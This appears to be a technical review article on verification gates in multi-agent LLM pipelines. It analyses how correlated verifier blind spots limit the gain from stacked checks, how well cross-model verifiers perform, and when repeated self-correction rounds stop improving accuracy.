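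The gates also relied on reference values, which few real pipelines have. They were programs that compared numbers with these values, allowing a 2% difference, and they made no model calls. A pipeline that already held the correct figures would hardly need an agent to extract them. Verifiers that depend on searches and a model's judgement will miss more errors and raise more false alarms. Singh and Pawar count one false alarm in 266 interventions, but 266 is also the number of planted errors that the gates caught, so their audit seems to cover very few correct figures.

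*Maat* (2026), which also runs fixed checks between agents, is closer to what a company could deploy. It compares each hand-off with rules written in advance, which can stop an invented discount from reaching an invoice or one patient's details from replacing another's. Its developers acknowledge that it can reject only defects that break one of these rules. A wrong figure that breaks none of them would therefore pass.

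### The survival formula

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors survive. If $s_k$ is the share of errors that gate $k$ misses, then

$$P(\text{survival}) = s_1 s_2 s_3 = 0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 10.6\%$$

They compare this product, 10.6%, with the measured 16.2% and attribute the gap to reformatted numbers, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". However, the product is the share of errors that all three gates should miss if they fail independently, and the gates actually missed 23.1%, more than twice that share. Fewer errors survived than the gates missed because some wrong figures disappeared from the text without being caught.

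The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, leaving about 85. If the gates had been independent, the second and third would have caught about 48 of these, but they caught only about five. All three used the same method, so a number in a format that the first gate missed was likely to get past the others too. An error that a verifier accepts however often it checks is called a blind spot, and adding more copies of the same gate does little to catch it.

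Singh and Pawar read the third gate's 89.3% miss rate as proof that errors become nearly unrecoverable once they are part of a narrative. But they again divided by all 346 errors, even though most of the wrong figures were gone before the third gate. The last column below divides by the share of errors still in the text, assuming that a gate flags only figures that are present.

| Gate after | Flagged, of all errors | Still in the text | Flagged, of those in the text (estimate) |
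|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

On this estimate, the second gate was almost as good as the first at finding the errors present. The third was clearly weaker, though the same method had already missed a disproportionate share of the errors that reached it. Detection gets harder in the Writer's prose, but by much less than the published rates imply.

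The table also gives some reason to doubt the advice to invest in the first gate before any other. That gate detected nearly all the wrong figures that were caught, yet 70.2% of the wrong figures were still present after the Analyst's step, so the Analyst must have not acted on many of its notes. The second gate flagged most of those figures again, and the share fell to 24.6% after the Writer's step. Repeating the correction may therefore have helped even though the second gate found almost no new errors. A version with only the first gate would have shown whether it did, but Singh and Pawar didn't run one.

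### Why inspection could limit the build-up of errors

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for frequent checks, which is that past errors leave less room for later ones. The argument concerns a single model writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the reasoning carries over to longer chains. Suppose a program may fail up to three tests and still be acceptable. If earlier mistakes have already caused two failures, a new mistake that causes two more makes the program unacceptable, although it would have been tolerable in a program with no earlier failures.

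Majumdar expresses this as a limit on $F$, the probability that an output of $L$ tokens is acceptable:

$$F \le \gamma(L)\,e^{-\varepsilon L}, \qquad \gamma(L) = \left(\mathbb{E}\,e^{-G_L}\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the minimum chance that the next token breaks the tolerance by itself, and $G_L$ is the total extra risk from earlier deviations. The more past errors raise the risk at later steps, the smaller $\gamma$ becomes. Majumdar's Proposition 7 introduces a verifier that inspects the text at intervals and replaces any faulty prefix with a sound one. Each deviation then adds risk only until the next inspection, so $\gamma$ is at least as high as it would be without inspection.

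The proof assumes a verifier that never moves the text further from the right answer, which excludes over-correction. Since $\gamma$ is part of an upper limit on $F$, raising it allows a higher $F$ but doesn't guarantee one. Majumdar adds that such a verifier can exist only where unfinished text can be checked. A program can test the syntax and types of half-written code, but nobody can judge whether a line of poetry suits an ending that hasn't been written. In this respect, financial figures are more like code, while a report's narrative about them is more like poetry.

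How much inspection is worth also depends on how often a step goes wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out the simplest case, in which every step succeeds with the same probability $p$ and no error is ever repaired. The number of steps a model can complete with overall success rate $s$ is then

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9% the figure rises to 693 steps. In one test, models looked up numbers and added them together. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% success, which by the same formula means roughly one error in 10,000 steps. If a check followed every such step, nearly all the checks would be on correct work.

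Real errors, however, aren't independent. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's earlier turns, its later turns also became less accurate. Larger models were no less prone to this, and even Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were affected. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This result removes part of the argument for checking reasoning models at every step.

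It doesn't remove all of it. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the running total was already wrong. After one early slip, a model can therefore pass that test at every later turn and still finish with the wrong total. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) measures the effect of such carried-over errors in a similar task. In one setting, missed values alone would have left 36% of the answers correct, but only 16.1% were, because later sums built on earlier errors.

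### Errors that later text does not depend on

In biographies, early errors seem to do much less harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o continue biographies from either its own first sentence or a falsified copy. One falsified copy gave Harrison Ford's birth date as July 14, 1943, instead of July 13, 1942.

| Factual precision | Original opening | Falsified opening |
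|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| All later sentences, including the second | 90.79% | 91.17% |

An error in the first sentence barely affected the second and had no visible effect after that. In ordinary biographies, a false claim made the next one slightly more likely to be false, but this effect faded almost immediately. Precision did fall in longer texts, but Zhao and colleagues attributed this mainly to the model running out of facts it knew well, which a check after the first sentence can't prevent.

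The two findings are compatible. Boeing's growth rate is calculated from its costs, whereas Harrison Ford's films don't depend on his date of birth. Some mistakes in biographies do lead to further errors, such as the mix-up that gave the ornithologist a football career. The placement of a gate should depend on whether later text uses the claim. This is often known in advance, for example when the Analyst will calculate with the Researcher's figures.

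A second experiment raises doubts about how much correcting the first error helps. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which a model got an obscure fact wrong and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model write the rest again, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But the result was similar in a control where they inserted a different wrong fact. Among the 97 answers where the model refused neither version, 45.4% had a later error after the right fact and 39.2% after the new wrong one, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.38).

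Part of the improvement probably comes from how the answers were selected. All of them contained later claims built on the first mistake, so almost any fresh continuation was likely to look better. The models also had little information about these subjects. When asked directly, they answered only 2 of the 111 items correctly, and one correct fact wasn't enough to produce the others they needed. Seventy-two of the answers came from ALLaM-2-7B, a small model, and the rest from Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. For obscure subjects at least, later claims need their own evidence, regardless of how a gate handles the first.

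The same paper also contains contrary evidence. Sadi and colleagues placed a false statement among true ones in a text and then asked about it, using worked examples to instruct the model to answer only from the text. With the longer texts, small models with the standard transformer design repeated the falsehood in at least 93% of cases, even when they had learned the right answer. An Analyst that works only from the Researcher's text is in a similar position. If larger models behave similarly under such instructions, the receiving model in a hand-off will repeat a false figure even when it could have recognised the error.

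### Where errors enter and where checks can reach them

Singh and Pawar planted every error straight after the Researcher's step, so their design favoured the first gate. In practice, that gate's value depends on how many errors begin at that step. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) measures how often planners, the agents that start the work in a pipeline, introduce errors. GPT-4o did so in 11.0% of cases on the easiest of three test sets and in 40.5% on the hardest. Gemini's rate on the easiest set was below 1%, so a gate after its plan would rarely have found an error.

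Failed runs of more complex systems tend to go wrong early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs and placed the original fault a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the failure, but in most of these no agent acted on it. One verifier detected that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

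An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 of the runs, but no response fully removed it. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind the deviation. Detection without correction was also the main weakness of Singh and Pawar's final check, and it achieves little at any point in a run. But Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their sample excluded runs in which a check caught an error and an agent repaired it. They also judged from the records which controls would have helped, and didn't rerun any of the agents with those controls.

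Other pipelines introduce many of their errors late. In book summaries built from summaries of smaller parts, Microsoft's VeriTrail traced 20% of the unsupported claims to the first stage, 47% to the middle stage and 32% to the last. In GraphRAG's answers about news stories, the first stage accounted for 15%, the summaries of related people and things for 41%, and the final answer for 22%. These shares are based on only a few dozen claims per version of VeriTrail, but different versions gave similar results. A check after the first stage would have missed at least four-fifths of these errors, and only a check on the finished text could have caught those from the last stage.

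Such a late change can be small. In one GraphRAG example, a draft answer said that problems with repairing and disposing of electric car batteries "may also contribute" to slow car sales. The final answer said that repair problems do contribute to slow sales in China. VeriTrail found no support for this in the texts it examined and traced the error to the final step.

Late errors can also do more damage. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026), medical reasoning chains that went from correct to wrong scored 0.477 for overall value, while those that went from wrong to correct scored 0.540. Some early errors never reach the conclusion. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs in which a wrong early candidate spread through later checks, and others whose final answer was right even though intermediate steps lacked support.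 A strict gate at every step would have stopped both kinds of run.

VeriTrail also weakens the claim that a final check comes too late to recover the original facts. Singh and Pawar's Reviewer couldn't recover them because it received only the Writer's text, but VeriTrail can also use the intermediate texts and, if necessary, the sources. With GPT-4o as the verifier, it scored 84.5 on the book summaries and 79.5 on the news answers, where the score is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. A verifier that retrieved passages directly from the sources scored 69.6 and 75.1. Access to the intermediate texts may not explain the whole gain, because VeriTrail also checks each claim repeatedly. Even so, a pipeline that saves each agent's output can leave some checking until the end and still trace a figure back to its source.

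## The case that the verifier's independence matters more than the number of checks

In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, three gates that used the same method caught few more errors than the first would have caught alone. Researchers who prioritize the verifier's independence expect this whenever the same model, or a similar one, checks the work again. They would rather add one verifier that makes different mistakes than repeat the check several times with one that has already accepted the error.

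Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, puts this argument in mathematical form. Han considers gates in series, where the system returns an answer only if every gate accepts it, and starts from the ideal case in which the gates' mistakes are independent.

### What independent gates would achieve

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, worked out that case. Let $p_0$ be the share of drafts that are right before any check. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability $\beta$ and a wrong one with probability $\alpha$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted answer is right are

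$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

Each added gate multiplies the odds by its own $\beta/\alpha$ if its mistakes are independent of those of the earlier gates. If a gate accepts right and wrong answers equally often, this ratio is one, and adding more gates like it does not help.

Suppose half the drafts are right, and each check accepts every right answer and rejects 70% of the wrong ones that reach it. The odds that an accepted answer is right start at 1 to 1 and rise to 3.3 to 1 after one check, 11 to 1 after two and 412 to 1 after five, when 99.8% of accepted answers are right. Errors fall exponentially with the number of checks, and four checks are enough for 99% reliability.

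### Errors that pass once tend to pass again

Han keeps this setting but lets $\alpha$ vary between errors, since some wrong answers are obvious and others are convincing. In an extreme case, 30% of wrong answers fool the verifier every time and the other 70% never do. The average false acceptance rate is still 30%, so the first gate works as well as before. But the only errors left are the ones that always pass, so later gates catch nothing and reliability stays at 76.9%.

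In general, an error that passes one gate with probability $\alpha$ passes $k$ of them with probability $\alpha^k$. (This assumes that, for any one error, each verdict is a fresh draw with the same odds.) Averaging over all the errors gives

$$m_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^k\right]$$

If right answers always pass, the share of all drafts that get through $k$ gates is $p_0 + (1-p_0)\,m_k$, and $p_0$ of that is right. The reliability of the returned answers is therefore

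$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,m_k}$$

When every error has the same $\alpha$, $m_k$ is $\alpha^k$ and the formula gives Aksu's result. $m_k$ shrinks more slowly if $\alpha$ differs between errors.

Han's worked example again has half the drafts right and an average false acceptance rate of 30%. The individual rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters $a = 0.7$ and $b = 1.63$. These values set the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer at 0.3:

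$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha)}{\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)} = \frac{1}{a+b+1} = 0.3$$

For a beta distribution, $m_k$ is a product with one factor per gate:

$$m_k = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{a+j}{a+b+j}, \qquad m_5 = 0.300 \times 0.510 \times 0.623 \times 0.694 \times 0.742 \approx 0.049$$

Five gates therefore give a reliability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.049), or 95.3%. The 0.049 is the product of the factors in the last column of the table, each of which is the chance that a gate accepts an error that has passed all the earlier ones.

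| Gates | Reliability if independent | Reliability with correlation 0.3 | Errors reaching the last gate that it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

The verifier is as good at the fifth gate as at the first, but the remaining errors are harder to catch because earlier gates have removed the easy ones. The failure rate after five gates is 4.7%, about twenty times what the independence formula predicts, and reaching 99% takes 15 gates instead of four. Han proves that with many gates the failures shrink roughly in proportion to $k^{-b}$. In this example, cutting them tenfold takes about four times as many gates, whereas two extra gates would be enough if the gates were independent.

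With the beta distribution in Han's example, the verifier has some chance of catching every error. Now suppose instead that it accepts a share $w$ of the errors every time, which makes them a blind spot in the strict sense. Then $m_k$ can't fall below $w$, and reliability has a ceiling:

$$r_\infty = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,w}$$

With half the drafts right and a blind spot of 10%, the ceiling is 0.5 / 0.55, or 90.9%. Better drafts also raise the ceiling. If 90% of them were right and the blind spot stayed at 10%, it would be 98.9%. Shrinking the blind spot from 10% to 1.1% with the original drafts would have the same effect, provided that the better model's remaining errors are no harder to spot.

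### When the gates also reject right answers

Real verifiers raise false alarms, and some right answers attract them repeatedly, such as correct code written in an unusual style. Han therefore lets $\beta$ vary as well. If $A_k$ is the share of wrong answers that pass $k$ gates and $B_k$ the share of right ones, then

$$r_k = \frac{p_0\,B_k}{p_0\,B_k + (1-p_0)\,A_k}$$

Another gate helps as long as the remaining right answers are more likely to pass it than the remaining wrong ones. Even if the verifier passes right answers more often on average, that guarantees only that the first gate helps. After many gates, the only answers left are those that pass nearly every time, and accuracy depends on how many of these are right and how many are wrong.

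Han describes each group by an exponent, $b_\alpha$ for the wrong answers and $b_\beta$ for the right ones. A larger exponent means that fewer answers in the group are almost certain to pass. For large $k$, the logarithm of the odds changes as $(b_\alpha - b_\beta)\ln k$, which allows three outcomes:

- If $b_\alpha > b_\beta$, almost undetectable errors are the scarcer kind, and further gates eventually always help.
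- If $b_\alpha = b_\beta$, reliability levels off below 100%.
- If $b_\alpha < b_\beta$, right answers that almost always pass are the scarcer kind, and further gates eventually do harm.

When both groups follow beta distributions, the effect of an extra gate changes direction at

$$k^\dagger = \frac{a_\beta b_\alpha - a_\alpha b_\beta}{b_\beta - b_\alpha}$$

In the harmful case, if the first gate helps, the best number of gates is $k^\dagger$ rounded up. In Han's example, the wrong answers are the same as before and the right ones have $a_\beta = 8$ and $b_\beta = 4$, so a single gate accepts 67% of the right answers. $k^\dagger$ is then about 4.3, so the best number of gates is five. The counts below come from applying Han's formulas to 1,000 drafts, of which 500 are right.

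| Gates | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Yield | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 333 | 150 | 48% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 165 | 48 | 21% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 12% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 28 | 9 | 4% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 1% | 62.3% |

Independence would predict 98.2% at five gates and almost 100% at twenty.

A verifier that rejects a third of all right answers is a poor one, though, and the reversal comes much later with a better one. If the verifier rejected every right answer with the same 5% probability, and nothing changed for the wrong answers, the thirty-second gate would be the first to do harm. Hardly anyone would build a pipeline that long, so for reasonably good verifiers, the diminishing returns and the ceiling matter more in practice than the reversal.

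### Accuracy among the answers that remain

The table also shows how little reliability alone reveals about a pipeline. Between the first gate and the fifth, reliability rises by almost ten points while the number of right answers falls from 333 to 91. The extra four gates withhold nearly two right answers for every wrong one. Aksu keeps the two quantities apart for this reason, since a system can look more reliable by declining more questions. Multiplying them gives the share of all inputs that get a right answer:

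$$\text{right answers per input} = \text{yield} \times \text{reliability}$$

A gate that only accepts or rejects drafts can't raise this product above $p_0$. The system has to write new drafts or repair old ones to do that.

False alarms can affect the reliability of the returned answers even if a system redrafts after every rejection. Han suggests that they only add work in this case, but Aksu's formula for such a loop still contains $\beta$. If each new draft has the same chance of being right, retrying increases the yield but doesn't change the proportion of accepted answers that are right. In the example with five gates, 11.5% of drafts pass, so ten attempts would produce an accepted answer about 71% of the time. Real yields would probably be lower, because a model that fails on a question once is likely to fail on it again.

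InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, a November 2026 article for software developers, reports a similar pattern in a practical benchmark of six reliability layers. Voting and self-correction failed to recover accuracy. Instead, they sorted records by how far a user could trust them and withheld the doubtful ones. The first step, data extraction, limited how much the whole pipeline could return. The article advises developers to fix that step before adding checks, to track yield as well as accuracy, and to replace generation with deterministic lookups. Withholding can still be worthwhile when a person handles the withheld records, but the comparison should then include the cost of that person's time.

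### How to measure the correlation, and what the theory leaves out

Han's correlation is easy to estimate. Take a set of wrong answers written by the pipeline's own model and have the verifier judge each one twice. If it accepts 30% of them on a single verdict and 15.3% on both verdicts, then

$$\hat\rho = \frac{0.153 - 0.3^2}{0.3 \times 0.7} = 0.3$$

The answers have to come from the pipeline's own model because a verifier may catch other models' errors well and still miss the ones this model tends to make.

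The ceiling is much harder to measure. Han simulated two verifiers, one that always accepted a fixed 10% of the errors and one that accepted those same errors 97% of the time. With five verdicts per error, the results looked almost identical, but they separated clearly at 50. In theory the first verifier has a ceiling of 90.9% and the second has none. For most pipelines the difference hardly matters, because an error that passes 97% of the time still has a 74% chance of getting through ten gates.

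All of Han's tests use simulated data, so they show that the method recovers a correlation built into the data, but not how large that correlation is for real verifiers. The model also represents everything the gates have in common with one number per error, which suits repeated calls to one verifier better than a mixture of different ones. Han's theory also covers only accepting and rejecting answers. If a pipeline rewrites flagged answers, the next verifier checks a changed text, in which some errors are gone and new ones may have been introduced, so the formulas don't predict what happens over several rounds of correction.

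### What the measured blind spots amount to

As evidence that blind spots are large, Han cites Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, for the finding that 64.5% of models' own errors survive self-checking. The experiment measured something else. Tsui took a wrong answer or a faulty solution and put it either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished reply, then let the model carry on. The score compares how often the model reached the right answer in the two cases:

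$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate when the error is the model's own}}{\text{success rate when the error is the user's}}$$

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of identical errors in its own reply would have a blind spot score of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the effect, so the models often had the information they needed to correct themselves but didn't use it. Tsui warns that the 64.5% figure results from the controlled design and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in actual use.

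Tsui's results only weakly support using a different model as the verifier. A pipeline that sends the draft to a verifier in a new prompt already presents it as someone else's text, and the models Tsui tested did well under that condition. Chain-of-Verification gets a similar benefit by answering its questions without seeing the draft.

Tsui's smaller test on natural errors is more relevant because the models had made the mistakes themselves and left them uncorrected. When Tsui presented the same mistakes as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to correct the rest, and Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the errors that a model could have caught. In Tsui's example, the user states the wrong answer without asking for a check, so asking for one might lead to more corrections.

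### Whether a different model catches more

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested independence more directly, using 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. Models judged their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. The paper measured the gain from verification as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. By this measure, one gate in Han's first example gives a gain of 26.9 points.

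Verifiers from a different model family brought the largest gains, and self-checks brought the smallest. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues partly explain the small gains from self-checks by noting that Qwen3 models already questioned their own work while solving in 96% of their outputs, and DeepSeek models in 73%, which left less for a separate self-check to find.

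Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but confirming a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as stating it. A second model therefore helps with fact-checking only where it knows something the first did not.

A verifier's strength may matter as much as its origin. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had OpenAI models check answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, so the verifier always came from a different family than the model it checked. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted between 5% and 9%. GPT-4.1 was also stricter with right answers. It flagged 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 15% of the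 right ones.

Aksu's formula puts these rates on one scale. GPT-4.1 multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 17. GPT-4o-mini would have multiplied them by at most 2.4 if it had never raised a false alarm. Matching one GPT-4.1 verdict would take four such gates with independent errors, and repeated calls to the same model are far from independent. This supports the view that adding gates is a poor use of money, but the improvement came from a more capable verifier, since the difference in model family was the same in both cases.

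Stronger drafting models make the verifier's job harder. When Rajput and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on easier mathematics problems and varied the size of the Qwen drafting model, the false acceptance rate rose from 12% for the smallest model to 55% for the 14-billion-parameter version, then roughly levelled off. They took one verdict per answer, so these rates include errors that a second check might have caught. The increase is still a problem for Han's ceiling formula, because a better draft may come with a larger $w$.

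The operator may not notice, because a verifier can't report errors it has accepted. In another of their experiments, the verifier's estimate of the error rate in delivered answers stayed at about 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

Other comparisons vary the verifier's strength and independence at the same time. *PROVE* (2026), a system that checks answers to questions about medical images, scored 0.821 when GPT-5.4 checked the answers and 0.726 when each model checked its own. The score is the chance of ranking a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing. Every model scored lowest on its own answers. But GPT-5.4 still scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the others scored 0.642 to 0.648 on theirs, so much of its advantage as an outside checker probably comes from its ability.

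Self-checks also aren't always the weakest option. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble finding errors in its own responses, which fits the independence argument. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's responses, and did better when checking its own. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest verifier of the three, couldn't identify errors in the stronger models' responses, even though it came from a different company.

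### Different companies, similar mistakes

Switching to another company's model may bring less independence than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what a verifier does with a claim and a piece of evidence. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts that into an equivalent number of independent votes:

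$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

At this correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth about 2.6 independent votes. On the main test set, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On the other two test sets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Gates in series demand unanimity, so the most relevant cases are the ones where all nine models agreed. That happened on 319 of 1,000 items, and the shared answer was right on 90.9% of them, where independent votes would have made it right 99.99% of the time. (The match with Han's 90.9% ceiling is a coincidence.)

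These figures may overstate the problem for fact-checking. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. In simulations, shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, but the models could also share an interpretation of the instructions that differs from the human one. About half of the mistakes on items that every model got wrong were pairs wrongly called contradictory. In a fact-checker, that tendency would produce unnecessary flags more often than missed errors.

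Studies disagree about how much using a verifier from a different developer reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same architecture, or were individually more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two responses is better, and found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. Both findings could be true if the best models are becoming more alike, in which case the benefit of switching developers would shrink as models improve.

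Even a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with decision models, which grade against a set of criteria faster and more cheaply. The LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. The shared mistakes could come from overlapping training or from criteria that every judge read too literally, but the data weren't enough to tell which.

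Besides different model families, Han lists other kinds of input, outside sources of truth and checks with tools as ways to reduce the correlation. For factual claims, these look more promising than another company's model working from memory. A search can give the verifier a fact that neither model has learned, and a lookup in a company's accounts can catch a wrong figure even if it sounds plausible. But the evidence also has to be separate, because two verifiers from different companies are likely to make the same mistake if they read the same misleading search results.

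## Whether second and later rounds still improve accuracy

When a pipeline rewrites rejected answers, each round can correct wrong answers that a gate would only withhold, but it can also make right answers wrong.

### The arithmetic of another round

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right before a round, $f$ the fix rate and $b$ the break rate. After the round, accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

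The round helps only if it fixes more answers than it breaks, which means that

$$a < a^* = \frac{f}{f+b}$$

Suppose a round fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. The break-even accuracy $a^*$ is then 80%. If 60 of 100 answers are right, the round fixes 8 and breaks 3. If 90 are right, it fixes 2 and breaks 4 or 5. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the ratio of fix rate to break rate needed to improve accuracy rises steeply with accuracy. It must exceed 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a round that breaks more than 5.3% of the right answers therefore lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

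Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, apply the same equation round after round. If $f$ and $b$ stay constant, accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$a_t = a^* - (1-f-b)^t\,(a^* - a_0)$$

With the rates from the example, each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 80%, from above or below:

| Accuracy of the draft | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Limit |
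|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 71.6% | 80% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 84.2% | 80% |

Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy across rounds. The predictions were close to the accuracy measured over five rounds with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-8B. In each round, the model saw only the question and its latest answer. When the researchers varied the initial accuracy, the final accuracy converged on the same value, so after enough rounds a better first draft no longer leads to higher accuracy.

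If the rates are constant and add up to less than one, a second round can't do harm after a helpful first one, because accuracy never crosses the limit. A loop that helps at first and then does damage must therefore have changing rates. The rates probably do change somewhat, because the easiest errors are fixed first. Suppose half the wrong answers have a 40% chance of being fixed in each round and the other half have no chance. The fix rate is then 20% in the first round, 15% in the second and about 11% in the third. Yang and colleagues report that their measured rates were stable enough to treat as constant, but they only asked the question again, without using a verifier to decide which answers to revise.

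### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Jie Huang and colleagues, turned Self-Refine's weak results in mathematics into a general objection to self-correction. As Reitich recounts, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 grade-school mathematics problems at first and 183 after one round of self-correction. When it revised only the answers already identified as wrong, the score rose to 195. A deployed pipeline doesn't have that information, so improvements that depend on it are weak evidence of how well self-correction works in practice.

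The totals published in Reitich also don't show how many answers GPT-4 fixed and how many it broke. It started with nine wrong answers and ended with eight more, so it could have broken anywhere from eight right answers, if it fixed none of the wrong ones, to 17, if it fixed all nine. The guided version never revised a right answer, so it must have fixed exactly four. The test was also severe because starting accuracy was 95.5%, so breaking nine of the 191 right answers would have cancelled out fixing all nine wrong ones.

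Tyen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could repair faulty reasoning when told where the error was, but were poor at finding it themselves. Other researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to self-correct, as in SCoRe. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether models not trained this way gain anything from revising repeatedly without outside feedback.

### When the gains end after one revision

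*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested up to five revisions with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In the main task, the model reads a mathematics question with a selected answer, which may be wrong, and picks which of four explanations leads to that answer. In the three procedures tested, a model revised its own answer repeatedly, revised after seeing two of its own independent answers, or revised after seeing the other model's answer.

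Almost all the improvement came in the first revision, and later gains were nearly zero under every procedure. Repeated self-revision levelled off immediately. Seeing another model's answer helped only once, and only when that model was the stronger one. The two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions, but this didn't produce further gains.

Newer models also failed to improve when they revised their own answers. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% after one revision, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Tao and colleagues argue that such revision amounts to answering again. They tested the five older models in the main study by comparing revision with a fresh attempt in which the model didn't see the draft. On the explanation task, the results were statistically indistinguishable for four models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when it revised.

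This would explain why the gains end so soon. If a revised answer is equally likely to be right whether or not the draft was, then $1-b$ equals $f$, and accuracy reaches its limit in one round. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a case close to this. GPT-4o combined four numbers to make 24, then revised its answer with Self-Refine. The reported percentages imply 98 puzzles, of which GPT-4o first solved 17. After revision, 6 of those 17 were still right (35%), and 27 of the other 81 had become right (33%). Accuracy rose from 17.3% to 33.7%. The formula gives a limit of 34.0%, so another round with the same rates would have added almost nothing.

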